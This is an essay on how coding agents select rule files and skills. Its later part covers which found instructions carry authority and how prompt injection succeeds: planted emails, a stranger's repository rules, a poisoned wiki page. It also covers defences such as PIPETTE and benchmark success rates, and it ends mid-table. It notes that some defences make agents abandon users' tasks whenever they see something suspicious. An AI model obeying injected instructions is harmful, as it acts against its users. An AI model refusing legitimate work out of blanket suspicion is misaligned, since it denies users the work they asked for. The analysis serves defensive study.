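An index becomes more useful as the collection grows. He, Zhao and colleagues tested this with novels in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026). Agents answered questions about a book in one of three forms. The first was the plain text. The second was a single skill whose SKILL.md listed the book's sections with short descriptions. The third made every section its own skill, so that all the section descriptions were in the context from the start. These are the scores on open questions in English, where 1 is a perfect score:

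| Harness and model | Books | Plain text | One index | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With one book, the index didn't help Codex. The agent searched the text for the names in each question and read only the passages around them, much as Opus 4.8 had found wiki pages by guessing. That approach worked poorly with 20 books, and the index raised Codex's score from 0.26 to 0.46 and roughly halved the cost (before any discount for cached text).

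In every 20-book task, agents working from plain text also had a catalogue, a file with a one-line summary of each book. But they had to open that file, whereas the skill descriptions were already in the context. The skills also listed what each section contained. Either advantage could account for the gain, because He and colleagues didn't test them separately.

The index doesn't always help. On questions about 20 Chinese books, Claude Code scored 0.50 with plain text and 0.40 with the index. He et al. write that a second level of routing never helps, but their appendix has an exception. On the same kind of Chinese questions, the Pi harness scored 0.33 with two levels, 0.14 with one level and 0.29 with plain text. One level is still the safer default, because the second level often lowered accuracy and required many more descriptions in the context.

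With skills, the alternative to an index is often to load every procedure in full. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, a report from the business software company Workday, compared the two in libraries of 5 to 100 skills. They hid a random code in the body of each skill and asked three small Qwen models for the code from the skill that fitted a request. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B:

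| Skills | Tokens: all loaded | Tokens: on demand | Correct: all loaded | Correct: on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,652 | 1,644 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 6,060 | 2,519 | 68% | 38% |
| 50 | 14,876 | 4,262 | 29% | 64% |
| 100 | too long | 5,184 | 0% | 79% |

The largest saving was 81.7%, for Qwen3-14B with 50 skills, and its share of correct answers also rose from 13% to 72%. For Qwen3-8B with five skills, there was almost no saving. Loading on demand takes an extra call to the model, so with 50 skills Qwen3-8B took 2.01 seconds per task instead of 1.75.

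Qwen3-8B's drop at 20 skills is the only case where a model chose skills less accurately with on-demand loading than with everything loaded. The scores are also uneven elsewhere. With everything loaded, Qwen2.5-7B did better with 50 skills than with 20, so the particular distractors probably mattered as much as their number. At 100 skills, loading everything failed because the text exceeded the test's 32,000-token limit, though a model with a larger context window could at least have processed it. The harness also prompted the model to name a skill to load, so the test doesn't measure the most common failure in ordinary use, where the agent opens no skill.

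Reading the full text of skills may not help an agent choose between them. When Chen and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B twenty complete skills instead of twenty names and descriptions, its choices clearly improved on only one benchmark, where the titles were uninformative. The longest prompt with complete skills was 124,000 tokens.

### An index of the code itself

A harness can also index a project's code, so that the agent finds the right file without a series of text searches. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested such an index in SuperCoder, a harness their company develops. The index combines search by meaning and by keyword with a map of which functions call which. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, three times each, with the two index tools on or off and everything else the same. They also ran the model in OpenCode, which relies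 on text search.

| | Index on | Index off | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed file ranked first | 77.4% | 33.3% | 58.4% |
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Cost per run | $1.15 | $1.19 | $1.32 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

A needed file is one that the reference solution changes. Files are ranked by the order in which the agent turned to them, and seeing a path in the index's results does not count as turning to a file. The index increased the share of solved tasks (p = 0.003) and cut the average number of turns from 36 to 28, but the cost per run did not change significantly. The cost per solved task fell mostly because the agent solved more tasks.

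Comparing SuperCoder with and without its index tools probably overstates what an index adds to a good harness, because without them SuperCoder found needed files far less often than OpenCode did with the same model. With them, SuperCoder's solve rate was about five points higher than OpenCode's, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.087). The costs cover only calls to the model, and a team would also have to build and run the index.

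A code index helps with text that the task already leads the agent to look for. It would find the file that defines the misspelt column, but not necessarily the rule against editing migration 42.

### When an index is worth having

Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, gives an approximate formula for the input tokens that selective loading saves in one interaction. Let $s_i$ be the length of optional section $i$ and $p_i$ the chance that the agent loads it. Let $r$ be the number of model calls, $B$ the text that every call repeats, and $T$ the length of the loading tool's description. Then

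$$\text{saving} \approx \sum_i (1-p_i)\,s_i - \left[(r-1)B + rT\right].$$

Selective loading saves the tokens in files the agent never opens, but each extra call to open a file resends the existing context. Suppose a team has ten rule files of 500 tokens each, and the agent needs one of them. Leaving the other nine unopened saves 4,500 tokens. If the context already holds 20,000 tokens and the agent makes one extra call to open the file with its ordinary reading tool, that call resends all 20,000, so the agent uses 15,500 more tokens than if the harness had preloaded every file. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the extra call costs the same as 2,000 uncached tokens, and selective loading saves the equivalent of 2,500 tokens. The saving grows over a long session, because every later call would resend the unneeded files if they had been preloaded.

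Nakasuji's experiments, mostly with GPT-5.5, show the same pattern. When each step needed a different part of a library of about 10,000 tokens, loading on request cut input by 73%, counting each cached token as a tenth of a token. When the agent repeatedly needed a skill of about 1,000 tokens, the cut was 12.6%, and the agent's longer outputs offset much of that saving. On single questions with a 2,000-token skill, a strong instruction to load sections before answering raised input by 48%. The main comparisons detected no difference in quality, but they weren't designed to rule one out.

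Token counts can also be a misleading measure of cost. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, compressed the output of Claude Code's tools by 38.4%, and the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool output had made up only about 3% of the cost, and agents sometimes took extra turns to recover what the compression had removed. An index with vague entries could also raise the cost if agents open several wrong files before the right one.

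An index therefore helps most when the collection is large, each task needs a small part of it, and the agent can't easily guess where that part is. The 163 skills in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) total 482,506 tokens, more than most harnesses could preload, but their names and descriptions take only 14,246. A capable agent will tend to bypass an index when it can find what it wants through descriptive file names and text search, as in the wiki and the single novel. This works well enough when the agent knows what it is looking for, but poorly for rules it doesn't know exist.

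Loading everything is simpler when the text is short or applies to every task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that preloaded a whole set of skills because their rules applied to all coding tasks, so the agent had nothing to select. In the project with migration 42, `database.md` contains a single rule, "migrations are append-only", which is shorter than the line in AGENTS.md that tells the agent where to read it. The team could replace that line with the rule, which would save a few tokens and remove the risk that the agent never opens the file.

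## How names, descriptions and the size of the collection steer selection

An agent decides whether to open a rule file before it has read the rule, so it can judge only by the pointer. As Lee and colleagues point out, editing a skill's body can't change this first decision if the name, the description and the rest of the context stay the same. If agents never open `database.md`, rewriting its append-only rule in capital letters won't make them open it.

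### Four entries for one rule

A short practitioner's note, *Agents navigate by deciding what to read next*, describes every pointer as a bet. The agent estimates how likely the target is to be relevant and what it would cost to find out. With a bare file name, it often has to open the file to learn whether it was worth opening. The team could write the entry for its migration rule in at least four ways, each of which would probably fail on different tasks:

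| Entry | A task it could miss | A task it could wrongly attract |
|---|---|---|
| `database.md` | "Fix the misspelt customer field" | "Speed up the orders query" |
| "Database migrations" | "Fix the misspelt customer field" | "Run the pending migrations on the test server" |
| "Read when editing a migration" | "Delete the migrations from before 2024" | "Finish the draft of migration 43", which has never run |
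| `database/migrations/**` | A correction to a migration in `plugins/billing/migrations` | A typo in that folder's README |

The first two entries name a subject, and an agent can work on that subject for a long time without doing anything the rule restricts. The third names the action the rule covers, so it matches fewer irrelevant tasks, but its wording is narrow. Deleting an old migration also breaks an append-only rule, but an agent that takes "editing" literally would not look the rule up. The path pattern needs the least interpretation but fails when files are somewhere unexpected.

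The request about the misspelt customer field doesn't match any of the four. As with Laravel's table of paths, the agent has to return to the index once it knows that the fix involves a migration. These expectations are based on the wording, and nobody has measured them for this rule. Lee and colleagues plan a related test that combines each of four levels of detail in a skill's name with each of four levels in its description.

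### Missing and shortened descriptions

Many published skills have little or no description for an agent to judge them by. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,315 skills from public GitHub repositories and found that 26.4% had no description, although the skills specification requires one. In 44.1%, the description was missing or shorter than 20 tokens. The problem varies between collections, and *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found empty descriptions in only 0.12% of the 78,361 skills it used, and a median description length of 21 words.

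Other descriptions are longer than they need to be. Gao and colleagues built a tool to shorten them, which works in three steps:

1. A model splits the description into clauses, each with one idea.
2. The tool removes clauses for as long as a second model, given test requests, still picks the skill from a list of six. Four of the others resemble it, and a model has written the fifth to be confusing, such as "OAuth 2.0 token refresh" beside "JWT authentication" (both concern logins).
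3. The tool installs the skill with its shortened description in Claude Code and checks that the agent still opens it for the same requests. If not, the tool restores up to three clauses, and if that fails it returns to the original.

The descriptions became 48% shorter on average. One marketing skill's description shrank from 87 tokens to 32, mainly by dropping a list of trigger phrases that repeated what the features already implied.

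Of the 600 skills tested, 64 did not trigger even with their original descriptions. For the other 536, the shortened description worked at once in 252 cases and after the tool restored some text in 245, while the remaining 39 went back to the original. Gao and colleagues report that routing was preserved for all 536, but the procedure almost guarantees this, since returning to the original counts as success.

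Of the 536 shortened descriptions, 284 (53%) passed the list test but then failed with a working agent. A description can therefore be good enough for a model that has to choose a skill and still not get an agent to open it. Liu, Chen and Zhang saw a similar gap between models that only chose skills and models that also did the task. Some of the gap in *SkillReducer* may be due to the use of different systems, DeepSeek-R1 for the list test and Claude Code for the agent test. Lee and colleagues also note that Gao's group did not report repeated trials under identical conditions, so some of the failures could be chance.

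### When a retriever chooses first

A harness can't put tens of thousands of skill descriptions in the context, so some systems use a retriever, a separate program that scores every skill against the request and passes a shortlist to the agent. The retriever can process the full text of every skill in advance, and it always returns something. The agent sees only the names and descriptions on the shortlist while it is working on a task, and it may not open any of the skills.

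Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba, tested how much a retriever depends on the full text. They used about 80,000 skills and 75 requests based on SkillsBench tasks and counted how often a skill the task needed ranked first. In each system below, one model finds 20 candidates and a second reorders them.

| Retriever | Original name and description | Rewritten description | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
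| Qwen3, two 0.6B models | 26.7% | 56.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3, two 8B models | 24.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| SkillRouter, two tuned 0.6B models | 27.3% | 52.7% | 74.0% |

The untuned retrievers' scores fell by 37 to 44 percentage points when the bodies were hidden. SkillRouter's score fell even more, but it had been trained on full texts. A retriever trained only on names and descriptions reached 51.3%, compared with 65.3% for one trained the same way on full texts.

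For the middle column, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a new description of each correct skill from its body, without seeing the request. This recovered much of the loss, so a better description can provide much of what the body contributes. But Zheng and colleagues rewrote only the correct skills' descriptions, which gave those skills an advantage over thousands of others with ordinary descriptions. That advantage would disappear if everyone wrote better descriptions. The retriever trained on ordinary descriptions also did worse with the rewritten ones, falling from 51.3% to 32.0%.

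The 37-to-44-point loss comes from a pool of 80,000 skills, where dozens may seem to fit a request and 21 words can't always separate them. With only twenty skills to choose from, Chen and colleagues saw little benefit from showing the full text, so an agent choosing among ten rule files might not gain as much from reading them all first.

With a retriever, the right skill must first be shortlisted and then opened by the agent. For requests that needed a single skill, SkillRouter placed it in the top ten 87.5% of the time. If the agent then opened it in, for example, 80% of those cases, it would read the right skill in 70% of runs. Zheng and colleagues also ran four models in Claude Code on the tasks. The agents succeeded on 14.9% of tasks with no skills, 32.7% with the correct skills supplied, 27.8% with SkillRouter's top ten, and 25.5% with the top ten from the best untuned retriever. SkillRouter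 led that retriever by six points in ranking but only two in task success, and the researchers did not test the difference in success for significance.

A retriever can also lower performance. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex scored 27.4% on one benchmark with the whole skill library available and 21.5% when a similarity search chose the skills. A retriever that also followed dependencies between skills raised the score to 34.4%. On the second benchmark, both retrievers beat the whole library by a few points.

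### Overlapping entries

Similar entries can make even a short list hard to choose from. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on lists where each skill had zero, one or two similar competitors, such as a skill for averaging numbers alongside one for adding them. With no competitors, both models chose correctly every time from 20 skills. One competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points, and two lowered it by 17 to 63. With ten basic skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o mini 37%.

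Current models are unlikely to confuse a sum with an average, but overlap still causes errors in newer systems. *Skill++* (2026) sorts the cases in which a system failed to select a skill it needed. In some, the system chose a similar skill instead. In others, the shortlist had no room for the needed skill because two skills covered the same other part of the request or a general-purpose skill took up a slot. In the paper's audit of 85 newly added skills that the system had selected, 18 had descriptions that claimed more than the body delivered. The rate among all skills may be lower, since an inflated description makes a skill more likely to be selected. Such a description diverts tasks from the right skill whether its author was careless or malicious.

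Most retrievers score each skill separately, so if one skill fits a request well, its near-copies also score well and crowd the shortlist. *Beyond Top-k Skill Retrieval* (2026) reorders the candidates with a penalty for redundancy. Reordering them this way found more of the needed skills, and the gain was larger on requests that needed several.

Entries can overlap even in a project with only a few rule files. Suppose `database.md` has the entry "Database rules" and `schema.md` has "Rules for changing tables". An agent that has to correct a column name could reasonably open `schema.md`, find some naming conventions and stop there, without seeing the append-only rule in `database.md`. Both entries are accurate, but they don't help the agent tell the files apart. Li recommends describing what is unique about each skill, as in "compute rolling 7-day average" instead of "process data", and merging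 skills that can't be distinguished this way.

Tests of the finished work may not expose these mistakes. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, therefore score selection separately. Each of their tasks comes with the skills it needs, two unrelated ones and three that look similar but don't apply. If $G$ is the set of needed skills and $\hat{S}$ the set the agent selected, the score is

$$s = \frac{2\,|\hat{S} \cap G|}{|\hat{S}| + |G|}.$$

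An agent that opens the one skill it needs and a similar but inapplicable one scores $2/3$, even if its work passes every test. But none of the inapplicable skills does the same job as the needed one. According to *One Skill Too Many* (2026), no earlier benchmark that checks a skill's written requirements installs two skills for the same job, so none could show one replacing the other.

### How selection changes as the collection grows

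Li's paper, from January 2026, is also the source of a common warning that selection collapses beyond a certain number of skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose from lists of 5 to 200 invented skills. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Li fitted a curve to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ is how steeply accuracy falls. The fitted $\kappa$ was 92 for GPT-4o mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

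The fitted curve is more gradual than the "phase transition" Li describes, and there is no particular size at which a list stops working. With values midway between those for the two models, the curve gives 89% at 20 skills, 70% at 50, 43% at 100 and 20% at 200.

The longer lists also contained more closely related skills, because Li drew the skills from 200 templates in 40 narrow categories. In another of Li's experiments, which used a different mixture of skills, GPT-4o chose correctly from 120 skills about 63% of the time, whereas the fitted curve predicts about 35%. The values of $\kappa$ therefore depend on the lists as much as on the models.

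Both models were old when the paper appeared. No newer study repeats the test exactly, but the newer studies suggest that newer models no longer show the steep fall below 100 skills. For instance, when Liu, Chen and Zhang asked models only to choose skills, the models still found most of the needed ones among 1,000 irrelevant ones. Those irrelevant skills probably overlapped less than Li's did, so better models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

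*SkillsVote* (2026) tests collections of up to 79,141 skills, which the model searches instead of reading as a list. With the full collection, GPT-5.5 ranked a needed skill first for 70.7% of requests, and GPT-5.4 mini did so for 52.0%. GPT-5.5 found every needed skill less often, with the complete set in its top ten for 62.7% of requests. This share fell for every method tested as the collection grew.

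Besides leading agents to open no skill at all, as Han and colleagues found, a larger collection takes more tokens to show in full. In *Graph-of-Skills*, GPT-5.2 Codex used 1.9 million tokens per task when it was given a whole library of 500 skills and 5.8 million when it was given 2,000, while the totals with retrievers hardly changed. At 200 skills, though, showing the whole library scored slightly higher than using the retriever that follows dependencies.

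The amount of text per skill also matters. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested MiniMax M2.7 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With 1,000 skills, the model scored 47.9% when it saw them in full and 72.1% when it saw compressed entries. Its score with compressed entries fell again at 2,000 skills.

### Grouping entries into levels

A long list can be divided into groups, so that the agent first chooses a group and then an entry within it. Li tested this with up to 120 skills in groups of three. For the larger collections, grouping raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

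The design favored grouping because each group had a clear function, such as "Summation", and no skill belonged to two groups. Within a group, Li's examples are near-synonyms ("Calculate Sum", "Compute Total", "Sum Numbers"), but only one counted as correct. A model could therefore lose a point for choosing a skill that would have done the same job, so it is hard to say what either accuracy would mean in practice.

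Real rules are harder to sort into groups. A rule about storing money as whole cents might be filed under "database", and an agent building a payment form would look under "forms" and not find it. The agent would see the entry in a single list, but with groups it would miss the rule unless it went back to check another group or the team listed the rule in both places.

Each added level also gives the agent another chance to choose the wrong entry. If it chooses correctly 95% of the time at each level, it reaches the right entry 90% of the time with two levels and 86% with three. When each level is a separate file, the agent must also decide to open it. If it does so 90% of the time and one index is already in the context, it reads the right rule in $0.95 \times 0.9 \approx 86\%$ of cases. Adding a second index in between lowers this to $(0.95 \times 0.9)^2 \approx 73\%$. The second level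 would help only if the single list were so long that the agent chose correctly from it less than 81% of the time.

A team with a few dozen rule files is unlikely to reach that point with a current model, since the models Liu, Chen and Zhang tested chose nearly that well from a list of more than 1,000. In He and colleagues' experiment with novels, a single level also worked better in most cases.

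Headings within one index avoid most of this drawback. According to the practitioner's note, an entry under the heading "Approvals" gives the agent more information than the same entry in an undivided list. The team could put `database.md` under "Before changing stored data", and the agent would see the heading and the entry together without opening another file.

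## Which found instructions an agent should obey, and whether it can tell

An agent has good reason to obey "migrations are append-only" when it reads the sentence in its team's `.ai/rules/database.md`, but not when it reads it on a stranger's web page, because the stranger has no authority over it. An instruction has authority over an agent when its author has the right to direct that agent on that matter, either as the person the agent works for or because that person has passed on part of the right. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies on which found text has authority, and their newest models resist most planted instructions in published tests. But an agent often has to guess who wrote an instruction, because the words don't prove it.

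### Authority, relevance and location

An instruction's relevance to the task and its location (the file, page or message where the agent found it) are easier to observe than its authority. Both are evidence of authority, but a relevant instruction in a trusted folder can still come from someone with no right to instruct the agent.

In the migration project, the team wrote AGENTS.md for any agent that works there. A developer on the team who starts an agent in the project's folder presumably wants it to follow the file, even if the request doesn't mention it. The file therefore has authority, but only over how the agent does this kind of work. The developer can still override it, for example by telling the agent to edit migration 42 in place. An instruction in the file to publish the developer's private keys would have no authority, even if a colleague had written it, because the developer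 never meant to hand over that decision.

The install steps in a README are for anyone who wants to run the software. If the developer asks the agent to install the project, the agent can hardly do so without the steps, and the request authorizes it to follow them. If the developer only asks what the project does, an agent that runs the steps exceeds its authority, even though the text and its location are the same in both cases.

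Suppose the developer's manager emails "forward this to the finance team", and the developer asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The manager may have the right to direct the developer, but that right doesn't extend to the developer's agent. The agent should mention the request in its summary and leave the forwarding to the developer. If the developer had written "do what my manager asks in that email", the agent could forward it, provided the manager really sent it.

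A rule file in a stranger's repository that the developer has just cloned may have the same name, location and even text as the team's file, and the harness loads it in the same way. But the developer may have cloned the project only to inspect it, and may never have seen the file. If the developer plans to contribute to the project, the agent should probably follow the file's formatting rules, since that is part of contributing. The plan to contribute doesn't authorize the agent to obey an order to download and run some other program, though. This file differs from the team's in who wrote it and what the developer knows about it, and neither fact is in the text.

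### Ranking the sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposes that models should learn to rank the sources of their instructions. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Operating systems dealt with this problem by giving programs different levels of privilege, and developers prevent SQL injection by not treating users' input as privileged commands. A model with an instruction hierarchy would likewise follow the more privileged of two conflicting instructions.

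According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), an earlier group trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between three levels of an instruction hierarchy. The 2026 paper extends this approach to five levels and weights errors by severity during training, so a tool result that overrides a platform's safety rule counts as a worse error than a conflict lower in the hierarchy.

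Models also learn to rank roles without special training. In most training conversations, the model obeys the system prompt, so it learns to give that role more weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement, because a model gives text more influence once the harness has put it under a privileged label. When the developer starts Codex in the cloned folder, for example, Codex gives the stranger's AGENTS.md the same role as the developer's own request. Researchers have also shown that text can gain influence by imitating a privileged label.

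Ranking instructions settles conflicts between them, but an unwanted instruction may not conflict with anything. For example, if a user asks for a summary of their inbox and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward a message, the model can do both. To reject the second instruction, the model must also treat some text as having no authority unless someone grants it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

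The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, has five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are OpenAI's fixed rules, system instructions, developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Tool messages rank below all five and have no authority. Quoted text, attached files, images and tool results are untrusted by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information rather than as commands. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 update list no change to this rule, though they mention "a few other small changes".

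Untrusted text can gain authority if someone delegates authority to it. The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, required an explicit instruction for this, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The 2025 edition also lets users delegate implicitly. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow instructions in AGENTS and README files and in relevant code comments.

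OpenAI tells the model to ignore found instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, and to follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction may be intended, the model should ask when following it could have serious side effects, and otherwise make its best guess and point out the assumption prominently. It should also consider how much the user probably knows about and controls the source. OpenAI considers an AGENTS.md in the current folder probably more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder, and gives a random web page no trust.

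Comparing folders doesn't help with the cloned repository, because its AGENTS.md is also in the current folder. The two files do differ in whether the user knows about and controls them, but the agent can use that difference only if it can find out where the repository came from.

Delegating authority to a source doesn't give authority to every instruction in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's wiki, where an attacker has added directions to disable two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask, even though the user chose the page. In another, a shop lets customers set the style of the assistant's replies but not their substance. One customer's preferences tell the assistant to end with a certain phrase and to grant any shipping discount he asks for. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse a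 request for free shipping.

OpenAI's rule, like Mistral Vibe's ranking, is awkward to apply to pointers. Read strictly, the rule lets the line about `database.md` give that file authority if the harness loads AGENTS.md as plain text in a user message, but not if the agent opens AGENTS.md with a tool. The developer presumably wants the agent to follow the migration rule either way, so the model has to rely on what the developer probably intended.

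Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. It classes documents, search results, tool results and reports from Claude's subagents as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information "rather than as commands that must be heeded". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take those instructions into account but let its principals' guidance determine what it does.

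That passage has nothing like OpenAI's sentence about AGENTS and README files. But Anthropic also asks Claude to respect standards that users expect but don't state, and a team's rule file is good evidence of those standards. On this reading, the append-only rule is evidence that the team does not edit old migrations, rather than a command, and the agent complies because the developer probably wants it to. A stranger's rule file is much weaker evidence of what the developer wants, so this reading handles the cloned repository better than comparing folders does. Claude must still judge how much evidence is enough. Anthropic advises it to trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website.

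These policies describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

### Whether a useful agent must be exposed

There is a simple argument that no training can make a useful agent entirely safe from injected instructions:

1. A useful agent must act on some of the text it finds.
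2. Legitimate and injected text can look alike.
3. Therefore, an agent that follows legitimate text will sometimes follow injected text.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the agent's job. A spam filter can treat every comment as material to classify, including one written to convince the filter that it isn't spam. Gloaguen and colleagues' results suggest that even a coding agent might solve about as many benchmark tasks without AGENTS.md. But a coding agent that ignored every instruction it found would break the team's conventions, and it couldn't follow a README to install software or carry out the steps on a wiki page when the user asked it to, so the premise holds for agents that do this kind of work.

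Treating found text as information doesn't remove the problem, because false information can also lead to harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives an assistant an income and a social security number and asks about a tax credit. The assistant finds a web page that recommends checking eligibility at a URL that includes both numbers. If the assistant believes the page, it will expose the user's social security number, even if it doesn't think the page has any authority over it.

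The second premise is strongest when the agent has only the words to go on. "Install packages from this address" is a normal rule in a company's project and a risky one in a stranger's, and no model can tell which it is from the sentence alone. An agent can do better if it also knows where the text came from and what the action would do. An attacker usually has to get the agent to do something harmful, which may stand out because it doesn't help with the task. Sending mail to an unknown address, for example, rarely helps to summarise an inbox. But some harmful actions look normal in the right task, since deploying software often involves sending code and passwords to other machines.

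The conclusion depends on how far the agent can tell the two kinds of instruction apart, and a simple inequality makes this exact. Let $a$ be the chance that the agent follows a legitimate instruction and $b$ the chance that it follows an injected one. Now consider every possible yes-or-no test of what the agent can see, including the text, its source and the task. For each test, take the difference between the share of legitimate instructions that pass and the share of injected ones that pass. Let $d$ be the largest such difference. It is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if some test always separates them. The agent's decision to follow an instruction is itself a test of this kind, so $a - b$ can't be larger than $d$, and

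$$b \ge a - d.$$

If an agent follows 95% of legitimate instructions and $d$ is 0.90, it must follow at least 5% of the injected ones. If $d$ is 0.99, the inequality allows it to follow none, so the argument doesn't prove that every useful agent is exposed. It does show that an agent can't be both obedient and safe where it can't tell legitimate instructions from injected ones. Attackers can also lower $d$ by making their text look more legitimate, as far as their aims allow.

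OpenAI seems to accept something close to the conclusion. It conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Training, labels and limits on action

Training can teach an agent to make better use of the differences it can already see. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. PIPETTE trains an agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request, so the agent doesn't have to decide from the wording alone whether text is an attack.

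The researchers tested small models on AgentDojo, an older public set of everyday agent tasks. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which were chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training, so it did not become safer by completing fewer tasks.

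Some defences stop attacks but can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. Agents trained by standard methods can learn to give up whenever they see something suspicious, and filters may discard a whole email along with the information the agent needs. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent behind it completed the user's task only 16% of the time. In terms of the inequality, such defences lower $b$ partly by lowering $a$.

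More attack data doesn't always produce a better defence. The same researchers trained one version of Qwen3-4B on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another version on 4,282 from a different tool. Against the worst of three new attacks, the model trained on the larger set failed on 19 of the 40 difficult tasks, and the model trained on the smaller set on 11. That gap could be chance, but the larger set gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. The researchers suspect that the larger set contained many rewordings of a few attacks. So a company that advertises how many attacks it trained against hasn't shown that its agent will resist a new kind.

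Labels give the agent more information about where text came from, which can raise $d$. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in marked blocks, and Microsoft isolates untrusted text with spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A label works well for the manager's email because it shows that the words came from an email and not from the developer. It works less well for the cloned repository, where the agent still can't tell the team's AGENTS.md from the stranger's if the harness labels both "repository file".

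Limits on an agent's actions don't depend on it knowing which instructions to obey. An agent with no tool for sending mail can't forward an email, whatever text it has obeyed. OpenAI wants the user and the agent to agree on a scope that sets which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask. The company likens this to least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access it needs. PYMNTS also describes Microsoft's FIDES, which enforces fixed rules on how information may flow through an agent system.

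These limits hardly hinder an agent whose task doesn't need the access. An agent can summarise an inbox without being able to send mail, but an assistant that answers mail has to be able to send it. Asking for approval helps only if the user reads the request. OpenAI warns that a scope with too many trivial confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically.

### How often injected instructions succeed

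Developers measure exposure by placing injected instructions in an agent's material and counting how often it acts on them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares several companies' models on one benchmark. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and with British and American government AI institutes. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results:

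| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The comparison may favour Anthropic, which helped design the benchmark and could have trained its models on similar attacks. But the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably too large for this to explain fully.

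The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For Opus 5, this gives about 3% after 15 attempts, close to the measured 2.0%. The formula fits an older result much less well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, but the formula gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Apparently every attempt fails in some situations, while in others one soon succeeds, so an average can hide a task on which the agent is easy to mislead.

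An attacker can also reach many agents with one web page. If 10,000 agents read a page whose attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, about 20 would act on it.

The kind of task and the safeguards around the model can matter more than the choice of model. These figures come from Anthropic's system cards of February and May 2026, as VentureBeat reports for Opus 4.6 and VentureBeat for Opus 4.8:

| Model and setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Chance of success |
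|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
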